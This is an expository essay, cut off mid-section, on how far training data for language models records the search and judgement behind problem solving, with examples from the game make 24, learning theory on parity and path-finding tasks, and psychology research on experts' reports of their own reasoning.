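# What training data records of reasoning, and what it records only as answers

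## What a record of problem solving contains and leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, such as books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Developers want these models to solve problems, not just write prose, and what a model can learn about solving problems depends in part on what people have written down about it. People who solve hard problems consider many options and drop most of them. They usually write down the result with a tidy argument for it, so training data contains results far more often than the work that led to them. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how much of the missing work they can put into training data, and in what form.

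### Four kinds of record

A record of problem solving can hold four things. The *answer* is the final result, without any argument for it. A *finished solution* is a correct argument from the problem to the answer, without the failed attempts. A *search trace* lists the steps in the order the solver tried them, including the *abandoned branches*, which are approaches the solver started or considered and then dropped. *Judgement* is the choice of which option to pursue and which to drop, whether or not the solver can state the reason.

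The card game make 24 shows all four in a few lines. A player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the game to test language models, and one of its examples starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13.

| Record | What it holds for 4, 9, 10 and 13 |
|---|---|
| Answer | (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) |
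| Finished solution | 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10. 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. 4 × 6 = 24. |
| Search trace | 13 + 9 = 22, leaving 4, 10 and 22. Nothing there gives 24. Go back. 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10, and so on to 24. |
| Judgement | Give up on 4, 10 and 22. Carry on with 4, 4 and 10, because 24 is 4 × 6 and a 6 is within reach. |

In this game the answer nearly contains the finished solution, since the expression shows the operations. Answers to other problems show much less of the solution. The answer to a school word problem is a single number, and the answer to whether a conjecture holds may be "no".

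The search is much larger than either. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), one of the follow-up studies to *Tree of Thoughts*, counts the moves available to a player. At the start there are 4 × 3 ordered pairs of numbers and four operations, which makes 48 moves. With three numbers left there are 24, and with two left there are 8. Multiplying these gives 9,216 sequences, which is somewhat too many because the count treats 13 + 9 and 9 + 13 as different moves. The finished solution contains three moves. It doesn't show whether the player saw them at once or after an hour, or that a different route, 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)), also works.

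A player who opens with 13 + 9 is left with 4, 10 and 22. Counted the same way, there are 24 × 8 = 192 ways to continue. None gives 24, and the closest is 22 + 10 ÷ 4, which is 24.5. Anyone can prove by hand in a few minutes that this opening fails. Such a proof is rarely available for hard problems, so a mathematician who drops an approach after a week usually knows only that it has not worked so far.

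To show a language model what searching looks like, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, wrote down their own searches, picked some at random and rewrote them in a uniform layout. The longest trace for these same four numbers, 4, 9, 10 and 13, ends in a three-line solution. To get there, the writer tries five first moves that fail, then a sixth, 10 − 4, and goes through 57 useless second moves before finding 13 − 9.

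Even so, these traces contain little judgement. The writer calls every first move "promising", including the successful 10 − 4 and four divisions that produce fractions, although the prompt's opening instructions are to avoid fractions. After rounding 13 ÷ 4 to 3.3, the writer lists a 24 (33 − 9) among the results but continues searching without explaining why. The reader has to work out that the result without rounding is 23.5.

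In a second trace by Sel and colleagues, the writer lists four first moves, notes four continuations of each, and then checks the continuations in order. The search ends when the writer finds a solution under the second move, 10 − 4. The writer never checks the continuations of the third move, 13 + 9, which leaves 4, 10 and 22. The trace therefore shows the writer abandoning that branch, but gives a model trained on it no evidence about whether this was a good choice.

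Yao and colleagues came closer to recording judgement on its own. They had a language model rate each partial position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for its chances of reaching 24, and kept only the best-rated positions. The correct rating for 4, 10 and 22 is "impossible". That word doesn't record the reasons for the rating, which might be a quick trial of combinations or just a sense that the numbers are too big. For research problems, there is no agreed notation even for the ratings. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that mathematicians have a formal language for proofs but nothing comparable for strategies, or for how plausible a conjecture looks after a few tests. He called such a language "more of a wish than a plan".

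### How a language model learns

Which of these records a model trains on matters because of the way training works. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares that forecast with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the actual token more probable. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down is

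loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave it a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms); if it gave it one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens and call the stage pre-training.

The training loss is a sum over the tokens on the page, so it leaves out anything the writer thought but didn't write down. If the page holds only the three-line solution of the make-24 problem, the model practices predicting 13 − 9 as the first step but not recovering from a false start such as 13 + 9. A model may still learn more from finished solutions than the sequence of steps, but it would have to infer the rest.

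After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. For problem solving, these are typically problems with solutions. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, so the same limit applies. The choice of examples matters more because there are fewer of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and nobody has to write out a solution in advance. A grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high reward more probable. For make 24, the grader can be a short program that gives a reward of 1 if the expression uses each of the four numbers once and equals 24, and 0 otherwise.

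*Outcome supervision* gives feedback based only on whether the final answer is right, so a model that makes two mistakes and reaches the right number by luck earns full reward. *Process supervision* instead gives feedback on each intermediate step, which requires someone to decide what makes a step good. The make-24 example shows why this is difficult, because 13 + 9 = 22 is correct arithmetic but cannot lead to 24.

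The steps that a grader would mark usually appear in the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has written out, much as a person uses notes on paper. This definition covers text that reads like a finished solution and text that reads like a search trace. Sel and colleagues sort the examples that people show to models along these lines into three types, none of which includes judgement as a separate part: problem and solution; problem, successive steps and solution; and problem, search process and solution.

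### Why published work leaves out the search

Most of what experts publish is finished solutions, and the complaint about this is older than computers that could read them. In a talk for the BBC the biologist Peter Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, answered his own question with yes. (The transcript bears the year 1964, while Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, date the talk to 1963. A programme listing from the BBC (1964) calls the airing of 4 January 1964 a second broadcast, which favours the earlier year.)

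Medawar argued that the scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of reporting false facts. In the biological papers he had in mind, scientists present their results as if they had collected facts without any expectations, and wait until the discussion to ask whether the facts mean anything. He traced this layout to John Stuart Mill's theory of induction, which holds that general truths come from unprejudiced observation. In Medawar's view, which he credited to William Whewell and Karl Popper, scientists start with a guess and use it to decide which observations are relevant and which methods to choose or discard. He wanted them to put the discussion first and admit the guess they had started with.

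That remedy is narrower than the complaint. Medawar wanted papers to include the scientist's expectation, which is a piece of judgement, but a paper that opens with the successful hypothesis can still omit the ones that failed. He also granted that his picture was somewhat exaggerated, and he made an exception for deduction. When someone derives a theorem from axioms, he said, discovery and proof can be the same act. If he was right, mathematics should be the field where the published argument shows how its author reached the result.

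Working researchers in the mathematical sciences describe work that write-ups leave out. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes its author spending weeks on some theorems and then writing up only the last day's work. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag, in an essay prepared with the help of an AI system, sketches a typical history: a conjecture, a proof that almost works, a gap, a counterexample, a changed conjecture, another dead end, a computer experiment, and finally a reformulation that reveals the right theorem. The published paper runs from definitions to lemmas to theorem. These accounts are two people's recollections, not measurements, but they agree, and they show that Medawar's exception fails because a correct proof can establish a theorem without following the route by which anyone found it.

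A written proof can leave out reasoning even when there were no dead ends to omit, as the textbook proof of Cantor's theorem shows. The theorem states that no function f from a set X to the subsets of X reaches every subset. The proof defines the set of all x in X that do not belong to f(x) and checks in two lines that f misses it, but it doesn't explain how anyone would think of that set. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) shows how a person could arrive at it. The person starts with the set of all x in X that have some property P, still to be chosen. For every y in X, this set has to differ from f(y), so some element must lie in one and not in the other. The only element to hand is y itself, and using it means that y must have property P exactly when y is not in f(y).

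Frieder and colleagues call an argument of this sort a motivated proof, a term they take from George Pólya. One of them, Timothy Gowers, has been building a database of such proofs. A motivated proof restores the reason for each step but not the search that led to it. Even if every step follows naturally from the last, the author may have spent a month trying steps that did not, and the proof leaves those out.

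To explain why authors cut so much, Frieder and colleagues point to journal page limits and to the standard for acceptance, which requires a proof to be correct but not to explain how it was found. Readers also play a part. Sontag recalls that his colleague Héctor Sussmann, in graduate lectures, would show the natural approaches that fail before showing the one that works. When Sontag tried this with undergraduates, some wrote in their evaluations that he made lots of mistakes.

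Leaving failed attempts out of papers can make researchers repeat work, whether or not a machine ever reads those papers. Sontag describes a mathematician who spends weeks finding out that a natural strengthening of a theorem is false, builds a counterexample, and leaves all of this out of the paper. Years later somebody else repeats the work, because the literature has no place for reporting that an approach fails and where it does.

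Tao has suggested why the convention lasted anyway. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, in remarks that appear in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he said that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked until "we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". He may have meant that a published proof was also evidence that someone had struggled through the problem and could explain the proof to anyone who asked. A machine-generated proof may have no such person behind it. Tao added that current AI tools are very opaque about their process, so adding their proofs to the literature would not fill the old gap in the record and might widen it.

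The collections of problems that developers assemble for mathematical AI follow the same convention. Frieder and colleagues surveyed them, from GSM8K (8,500 school word problems) and MATH (12,500 competition problems with step-by-step solutions) to NaturalProofs (about 25,000 theorems with their proofs). Nearly all pair a question with a response, or a theorem with its proof. They wrote that no datasets described the stages in between, such as trying out intermediate conjectures, looking for a counterexample when a proof stalls, or borrowing an idea from a similar theorem. Their survey ends in December 2024 and excludes collections derived from existing datasets, so it does not cover the large volume of reasoning text that models have produced since.

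### Text that keeps the rejected options

Written text contains more than answers. Textbooks and papers are full of finished solutions, which include the steps as well as the answer. Some kinds of writing also keep the rejected options, usually because readers need them.

In clinical case conferences, a physician works through a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, and rules them out one by one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed such conferences from the Massachusetts General Hospital since the 1920s. In the classic format, the physician gets the history, the examination and the test results, but not the diagnosis. After the physician commits to a diagnosis, a pathologist presents the finding that settles the case. The printed text therefore records the rejected diagnoses, the reasons for rejecting them, and a judgement the physician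 made before knowing the outcome. However, the physician prepares the presentation in advance and has time to drop the weakest ideas beforehand.

Programmers who want to change the Python language write a Python Enhancement Proposal. The guidelines ask them to include a section on "Rejected Ideas" with the reason for each rejection, partly to stop people from raising the same ideas again. Proposal 572, from 2018, introduced a way to name a value in the middle of an expression, using ":=". It lists the alternative spellings its proposers rejected. One was the word "as", which reads well in English but already has other meanings in Python, so they thought it would confuse people. The list records what they rejected and why. But they wrote it after the debate, and it leaves out the order in which they had the ideas and how long they held on to the bad ones.

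The best record of mathematical problem solving comes from Polymath, a series of projects in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public. Gowers started the first on his blog in early 2009 and invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if you fill any fixed fraction of the cells of a noughts-and-crosses board, the filled cells must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Participants posted half-formed ideas, and others replied with objections, repairs and counterexamples. Within about six weeks they had a proof, which they published under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. Anyone can therefore compare the finished proof with a record of the search for it. It is rare to have both, and even here the comments contain only what people thought worth typing.

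Revision histories differ from the other three because software saves them without anyone deciding that a failure is worth writing up. Version control keeps earlier states of a program's code, often with a note on each change. Just before the release of version 5.3 of the Linux kernel in September 2019, Linus Torvalds took out a change that had made a file system read the disk more efficiently. The change was sound, but with fewer disk operations at start-up, the kernel collected less of the unpredictable timing it uses to make random numbers, and some machines hung while they waited for more. Torvalds explained this in his note, and the history also keeps the abandoned version. Many changes have no such note, and programmers often combine a string of false starts into a single clean change before they share it.

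The claim that training data records only answers is close to right for mathematics journal articles and the curated problem sets that Frieder and colleagues surveyed, if finished solutions count as answers. It is wrong for pre-training text as a whole. Frieder and colleagues say that this text includes question-and-answer sites, blogs and teaching material, though they add that its quality is hard to control and that it gives a model only a weak signal. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of it records the search for a solution, because the developers of the largest models seldom publish what they train on. Coverage also varies by type of problem. According to the Computational Complexity post, the internet has plenty of text and video on how to solve competition problems, while research papers give little beyond theorems and proofs, and perhaps some intuition.

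The same post considers an extreme solution, which is to give every mathematician a camera, record every conversation and scribble, especially the ideas that fail, and train a model on all of it. Its author doubts this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain afterwards how a clever idea came to them.

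## What can be learned from answers and finished solutions alone

Filming mathematicians at work would be unnecessary if a learner could infer their methods from their results. Researchers have used small artificial problems to study how far this is possible. They choose the hidden method themselves, so they can measure how many examples and how much computation a learner needs to find it.

### A rule hidden in ten bits

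In one parity problem, a learner sees labeled strings of ten bits and has to predict the label of a new string. Each label is the XOR of the bits in the same three hidden positions, say 2, 5 and 9, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The label is the answer. A finished solution also contains a partial result, the XOR of bits 2 and 5, which the solver then combines with bit 9.

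| String | XOR of bits 2 and 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110100101 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100001010 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011000111 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001110000 | 1 | 1 |

There are only 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten. Any two different choices give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong candidates that remain. After 14 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate survives is below 1 per cent. A person with a list of all 120 could find the rule from the answers by crossing out candidates.

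Neural networks learn from a gradient rather than from a list of candidates. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly, and training moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well when a partly right guess scores better than a wrong one, but in a parity problem a guess with two of the three positions right scores exactly as badly as a guess with none. Half of the strings where bit 2 is 1 have the label 1, and so do half of those where bit 2 is 0. Even someone who knew both bit 2 and bit 5 could predict the label no better than by tossing a coin.

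The difficulty grows quickly with the length of the string. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier bound on how much the gradient can depend on the secret:

variance of the gradient across possible secrets ≤ F² / N

Here N is the number of possible secrets, and F is an upper limit on how strongly the model's output responds to changes in its parameters. With N = 120, the gradient can typically differ by about a tenth of F from one secret to another, which may be enough for training to follow. With 32 secret positions among 64 bits, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ and the typical difference is less than a billionth of F, so small arithmetic errors can hide it.

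That bound assumes a gradient averaged over all possible strings. Kim and Suzuki proved a version for finite sets of examples, in which the guarantee of failure gets stronger as the number of examples grows. In a small set, two different rules agree slightly more or less than half the time by chance, so the gradient carries some information about the secret. These chance deviations average out in a larger set.

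Other methods avoid this problem. Each labelled string is a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions belong to the secret. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the rule from a number of examples proportional to the length of the string. It works because it combines examples, whereas the training they analyse handles each example separately and averages the results.

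### What the partial results add

If the record includes the XOR of bits 2 and 5, the learner has two small problems instead of one larger one. It must find which of the 45 pairs of bits produces the partial result, and then which of the eight remaining bits turns that result into the answer. Without the partial result, it would have to get both choices right at once. The saving is modest for three secret bits, but for 32 it determines whether the problem is feasible.

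Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied networks that learn to compute the XOR of the bits at d/2 secret positions in a string of d bits. After each string, the training text listed the XOR of each neighbouring pair of secret bits, then the XOR of each neighbouring pair of results, and so on up to the answer. They proved that the number of training steps a network needs grows only polynomially in d when the text includes these partial results, but that with the answers alone, its error rate stays close to one half unless the number of training steps grows exponentially.

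The proof assumes a very wide Elman network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. It also assumes that each partial result depends on only a few earlier ones, and that during training the network is given the correct earlier results even where its own predictions were wrong, a practice called teacher forcing. The negative half of the result covers only gradient descent on the full average. Wies and colleagues note that a network trained on random samples can learn parity efficiently if it starts from elaborately constructed parameters.

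They also ran the comparison on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, with strings of 8 to 256 bits. The transformer had learned nothing about the 32-bit problem after more than two million steps without partial results, but it learned the problem easily with them.

Wies and colleagues' most general theorem covers any yes-or-no function that a computer can work out in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates, of manageable size, can compute any such function, and if the training text lists the output of every gate, the same kind of network can learn the function efficiently. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from answers alone, unlike parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn. But whoever supplies the gate outputs must already know a method for computing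 the function and run it. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few partial results would give a similar advantage.

Kim and Suzuki obtained a sharper result for a one-layer transformer, showing that a single training step is enough with teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples. For each partial result, that step strengthens the model's connections to the positions of the two earlier values that produced it and hardly changes the rest. This follows from the gradient. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the gradient for each partial result contains sums over the examples of that result times two earlier values. When those two values are the ones that produced the result, every product is 1 and the sum equals the number of examples. For any other pair, the products are +1 and −1 about equally often and nearly cancel.

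To make this work, Kim and Suzuki gave the model a lot of help. They built in a function that turns the average of two values into their XOR, and they made the model choose which values to combine by position alone, so it only had to learn which positions to use. Their proof that answers alone are not enough also assumes the least favourable kind of error in the gradient. With a realistic number of examples, the proven gap between the two kinds of training is modest, and it becomes exponential only when the number of examples is exponential too.

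In their experiments, which used 64-bit strings with up to 32 secret positions, a model trained on answers alone never improved on a constant guess. Adding the partial results to the training data was not enough when the model had to build each step on its own earlier predictions, because its errors piled up and its final answers were never better than chance. The model succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier steps, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

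### How many answers a trace is worth

These results are about computation, since the answers already determine the rule. A record of the steps can also reduce the number of examples needed, however much computing power the learner has. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) quantifies this reduction.

They consider a learner that knows a set H of possible rules, each of which turns an input into some steps and an answer. One of them is the true rule. The learner picks any rule that matches all the examples so far, and it succeeds if the answers of that rule are wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Wrong steps don't count against it. The danger is a bad rule, one with an error rate above ε, that happens to match every example. Altabaa and colleagues measure how well the steps expose such rules:

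I(ε) = the smallest value, over all bad rules h, of −log P(h gives the same steps and the same answer as the true rule)

where P is the probability on a random input. A bad rule matches one example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m independent examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). Adding this up over all the rules in H gives the number of examples that is enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ:

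m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, the standard bound has ε in place of I(ε), so one example with its steps is worth roughly I(ε)/ε bare answers. Suppose the hardest bad rule to detect gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand but goes through different steps on half of all inputs. Then I(ε) is log 2, or 0.69, and one example with steps is worth about 690 answers. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound with I(ε) in the same place, so a better learning method could not remove the dependence on it.

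The ratio varies widely between problems. In one simulation the hidden rule was a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol, moves between a few states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The trace listed the states the machine passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted a ratio of about 600, and the measured reduction in examples was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the trace. In a second simulation, each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the measured factor was about 5, compared with a predicted 6.

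For the ten-bit parity problem, which Altabaa and colleagues don't discuss, the formula shows that adding the partial result doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Consider the wrong rule that uses bits 2, 5 and 10. Its partial result is always right and its answer is right half the time, so I(ε) is log 2. With answers alone, any wrong rule is also caught half the time, so the formula gives 14 examples at 99 per cent confidence with or without the partial result. Wies and colleagues and Kim and Suzuki added partial results, which help because they make the rule easier to compute from the examples, whereas the automaton's states also add information about the rule.

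The wording of a trace also affects how much can be learned from it. The partial results in the table are bare values. If the writer had put "bit 2 and bit 5 are equal, now bit 9", a single example would reveal the whole rule, and I(ε) would be infinite. At the other extreme, steps unrelated to the answer add nothing.

Recorded steps can even harm learning. The bound assumes that some rule in H reproduces both the answers and the steps. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which one rule in H gets every answer right but none can reproduce the steps. A learner that tries to fit the steps then has no guarantee of learning anything, and would do better to ignore them. Human experts' solutions might sometimes pose this problem for a language model, if they depend on leaps the model cannot make, but we can't tell from the theory how often this happens.

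In all of this work, the added text is all or part of a finished solution. Every step is correct and leads towards the answer, with no failed attempts such as trying a wrong pair of bits and then giving up on it. The results are good evidence that models can learn much more from finished solutions than from answers alone, but they don't show whether models would learn even more from abandoned attempts.

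### A finished solution that fails to teach

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a problem in which a complete and correct solution teaches a model almost nothing about the one hard decision. The problem uses a "path-star" graph, which has a start node in the centre and several arms leading outwards that never branch or meet. The model gets the graph's connections in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

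An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms. With its connections shuffled, a training text could contain, in this order:

- the connections 2–7, 4–9, 10–6, 4–8, 1–3, 5–10, 8–2, 9–1 and 4–5;
- the question, which is to go from 4 to 7;
- the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

A person would probably work backwards from the goal, 7. The only connection into 7 comes from 2, and the only one into 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start. So the path begins with 8. The person would then write the path in the opposite order from how they found it.

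During training, the model predicts each node of the path from the correct nodes before it. To predict 2 after 8, it can find the connection that begins with 8 and copy the other end. It can predict 7 after 2 the same way, and neither step requires knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat fails only at the first fork, because three connections begin with 4.

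Once the model has learned the trick, the later nodes produce almost no loss, and it can learn only from the choice between 8, 5 and 9. To work out the right choice, the model has to trace the arm back from the goal without writing anything down. If it gets one link wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node, and getting the other links right doesn't help. The parity problem has the same difficulty. The model learns that the next node must be a neighbour of the start and picks one at random, so its accuracy is 1 divided by the number of arms.

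The experiments matched this closely. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the large version of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, all three found the right path about 49 per cent of the time with two arms, 19 to 20 per cent with five, and 8 to 10 per cent with ten. To check that the models had learned the trick, the researchers started them on a randomly chosen arm, and the models followed it to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the goal was there.

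Writing the path in reverse removed the difficulty. With 7, 2, 8, 4 as the target, each node can be found from the one before by a single lookup. All three models then scored at least 96 per cent on graphs with up to ten arms. The reversed text contains the same nodes as the forward text, but in the order in which a solver could find them. This difference in order also explains why the result is compatible with that of Wies and colleagues. In their parity texts, the partial results come before the answer that depends on them, while in the forward path, the nodes that would justify the first choice come after it.

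Bachmann and Nagarajan also kept the forward order but hid the correct path from the model's input, so it had to predict all the nodes at once. GPT-2 then scored about 98 per cent or more on graphs with two, five and ten short arms. It scored zero on the graph with two arms of twenty nodes and on the one with twenty arms. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them. In the successful run they examined node by node, GPT-2 learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had learned the backward method without being shown it.

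### How general the failure is

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens wherever a writer must settle something late in the text before writing something early, as in a novel whose twist depends on a secret revealed near the end. They did not test this. Their results on three-digit addition fit their account. Predicting all the digits at once took fewer training steps than the usual method, and writing the digits in reverse took fewer still. They say that they have no formal proof and tested no very large models, and that a model whose earlier training included path-finding with explicit steps might solve the problem.

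Frydenlund repeated the experiment with small transformers and got the same failure. He then changed the text but kept ordinary training and the forward path. He first listed each arm's connections together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. All 11 training runs succeeded with two arms, but only one of 11 succeeded with five. When he also put the question before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. When he shuffled the individual connections, every run failed, even with the question first.

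This is evidence that predicting one token at a time is not the whole problem. At each token, such a model can use only earlier tokens, so if the question comes last, it has to process the graph without knowing which node matters. If the connections are in random order, it also has to reassemble the arms. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty comes partly from how the text presents the graph. His easier version reveals some of the solution, since an arm listed in order is already a path, and he calls the result unsatisfying for that reason.

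Both studies also found that models trained to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy, still scored at chance. The first choice is therefore too hard to learn alone, even without the copying trick. The trick matters because the later nodes could have taught the model to follow an arm, but the model learns to copy them instead.

### Absent, or present but hard to extract

The data in the parity and path-star problems contain everything the learner needs. Fourteen labelled strings almost always determine the parity rule, and a few lines of code can trace an arm back from its goal. When a model fails on such data, a developer can help it without learning anything new about how people solve the problem, for instance by reordering the text or having a program write out the partial results. Reinforcement learning is another way to help a model learn more from answers.

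A finished solution may contain no record of the search that produced it, as with the three-line solution in make 24. If two people search differently but their finished solutions match on every problem, then P in the formula of Altabaa and colleagues is 1, and −log 1 is 0, so a learner can't tell the two people apart from any number of finished solutions. The learner can't recover either person's search from this data, but it may still develop one that works as well or better.

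It is hard to tell from a model's failure whether the answers follow a rule it didn't learn or no rule at all. A network trained on the answers to the 64-bit parity problem gets about half of the new strings right, which is no better than it would do if the labels were coin tosses. Researchers know that the real labels follow a rule because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the rule behind a mathematician's choice of what to try next, so the obvious step is to ask the mathematician.

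## What experts can report about their own reasoning

A mathematician who explains why she tried one approach before another may be remembering her reasons or making them up, and she may not know which. Psychologists disagree about how far to trust such reports. Their reliability depends heavily on what she is asked and when.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually can't say how. This is *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words.

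Polanyi considered the objection that a witness can communicate some of this knowledge with the right tool. A witness who couldn't describe a face could still give police a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi replied that the witness still can't say how they matched the nose they remembered to the one in the picture.

Experts may likewise be able to explain some of what they leave out if asked in the right way, but unable to explain the rest under any questioning. It is hard to measure how much there is of each, because a failed interview looks the same whether the expert was asked the wrong questions or could not have answered any.

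Henri Poincaré gave a famous account of the second kind. He wrote that a central idea about Fuchsian functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. If he was right, questioning him would not have recovered the missing steps.

### Explanations after the fact

Most people have an answer when asked why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually arrive at these answers by judging what would plausibly have caused the behaviour, not by observing their own thinking. The answer is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

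Their best example from problem solving is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. They told him it had just dawned on them, and one participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

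After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even those reports are doubtful, because Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that it had helped and that the moving cord had played no part.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to judge the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

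Another experiment tested where the explanations come from. Students read an extract from a John Updike novel, and some were given a version without a passage about a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shortened version, and saw the passage only afterwards, predicted almost the same effect. Those who had read the full version therefore seem to have known no more about the passage's effect on them than people who were guessing.

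The evidence has gaps. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply to the article, argues that its review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objects to the comparison with outsiders, since people who can observe their own thinking might still give the answer an outsider would guess. That objection is weaker for the Updike extract, where both groups were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, because they had questioned people only after the response, though sometimes just seconds later.

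### Why it helps to speak during the task

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished explaining a decision afterwards from saying whatever is on one's mind while working. The second produces a *think-aloud protocol*.

Their argument rests on a model of memory. While people work on a problem, the information they are attending to is in short-term memory, and they can voice it with little extra effort. Ericsson and Simon describe three levels of reporting:

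1. At the first level, the thought is already in words. A player of make 24 who is silently saying "thirteen minus nine" says it aloud.
2. At the second, the speaker has to translate something into words, such as a picture of how chess pieces might move.
3. At the third, the speaker has to select or infer something, for instance because the experimenter wants a reason for each move.

Requests at the third level can change a person's thinking by directing their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. They also encourage people to invent reasons. A player who never considered why they subtracted first has no reason in memory to report, so they have to infer one.

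When people report their reasoning after a delay, they forget the details of particular attempts. Experimenters also often ask a general question, such as how participants did the tasks, which makes participants piece together an answer from whatever they recall. Practice makes reasoning harder to report too, because the steps of a task become automatic with repetition and fewer of them pass through attention. Experts have had the most practice, so this particularly affects attempts to record their reasoning.

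Ericsson and Simon treated what people say as evidence to be explained, not as a direct view of the mind. A participant who merely agrees that they used subgoals might not remember any. But if they name particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, the report is much harder to explain without assuming that the subgoals were in memory.

The two sides agree that people often get the causes of their behaviour wrong when they explain it later, but disagree about why. Nisbett and Wilson thought that even correct reports came from people's theories about what usually causes what. Ericsson and Simon thought that people can report what they attended to, and that the famous errors came from asking about things they had not. Maier's results fit both accounts, since people may never have noticed that the moving cord influenced them.

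The disagreement matters less for training data than it might seem. If a player says "thirteen plus nine, twenty-two, no, too big", that is good evidence that they considered 22 and dropped it, and fairly good evidence that they were thinking about its size. It doesn't show why they thought of adding 13 and 9. A think-aloud protocol can therefore record much of the search, but it records the person's judgement only where they put it into words.

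### Thinking aloud on make 24

Classic think-aloud studies had one or a few participants, because somebody had to transcribe and code every recording. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both jobs and used the method to study make 24, which they call the Game of 24. They recruited 640 people through Prolific and asked them to say everything that went through their minds as they each attempted ten problems, with up to three minutes per problem. Software checked for speech every 20 seconds and prompted quiet players to talk more.

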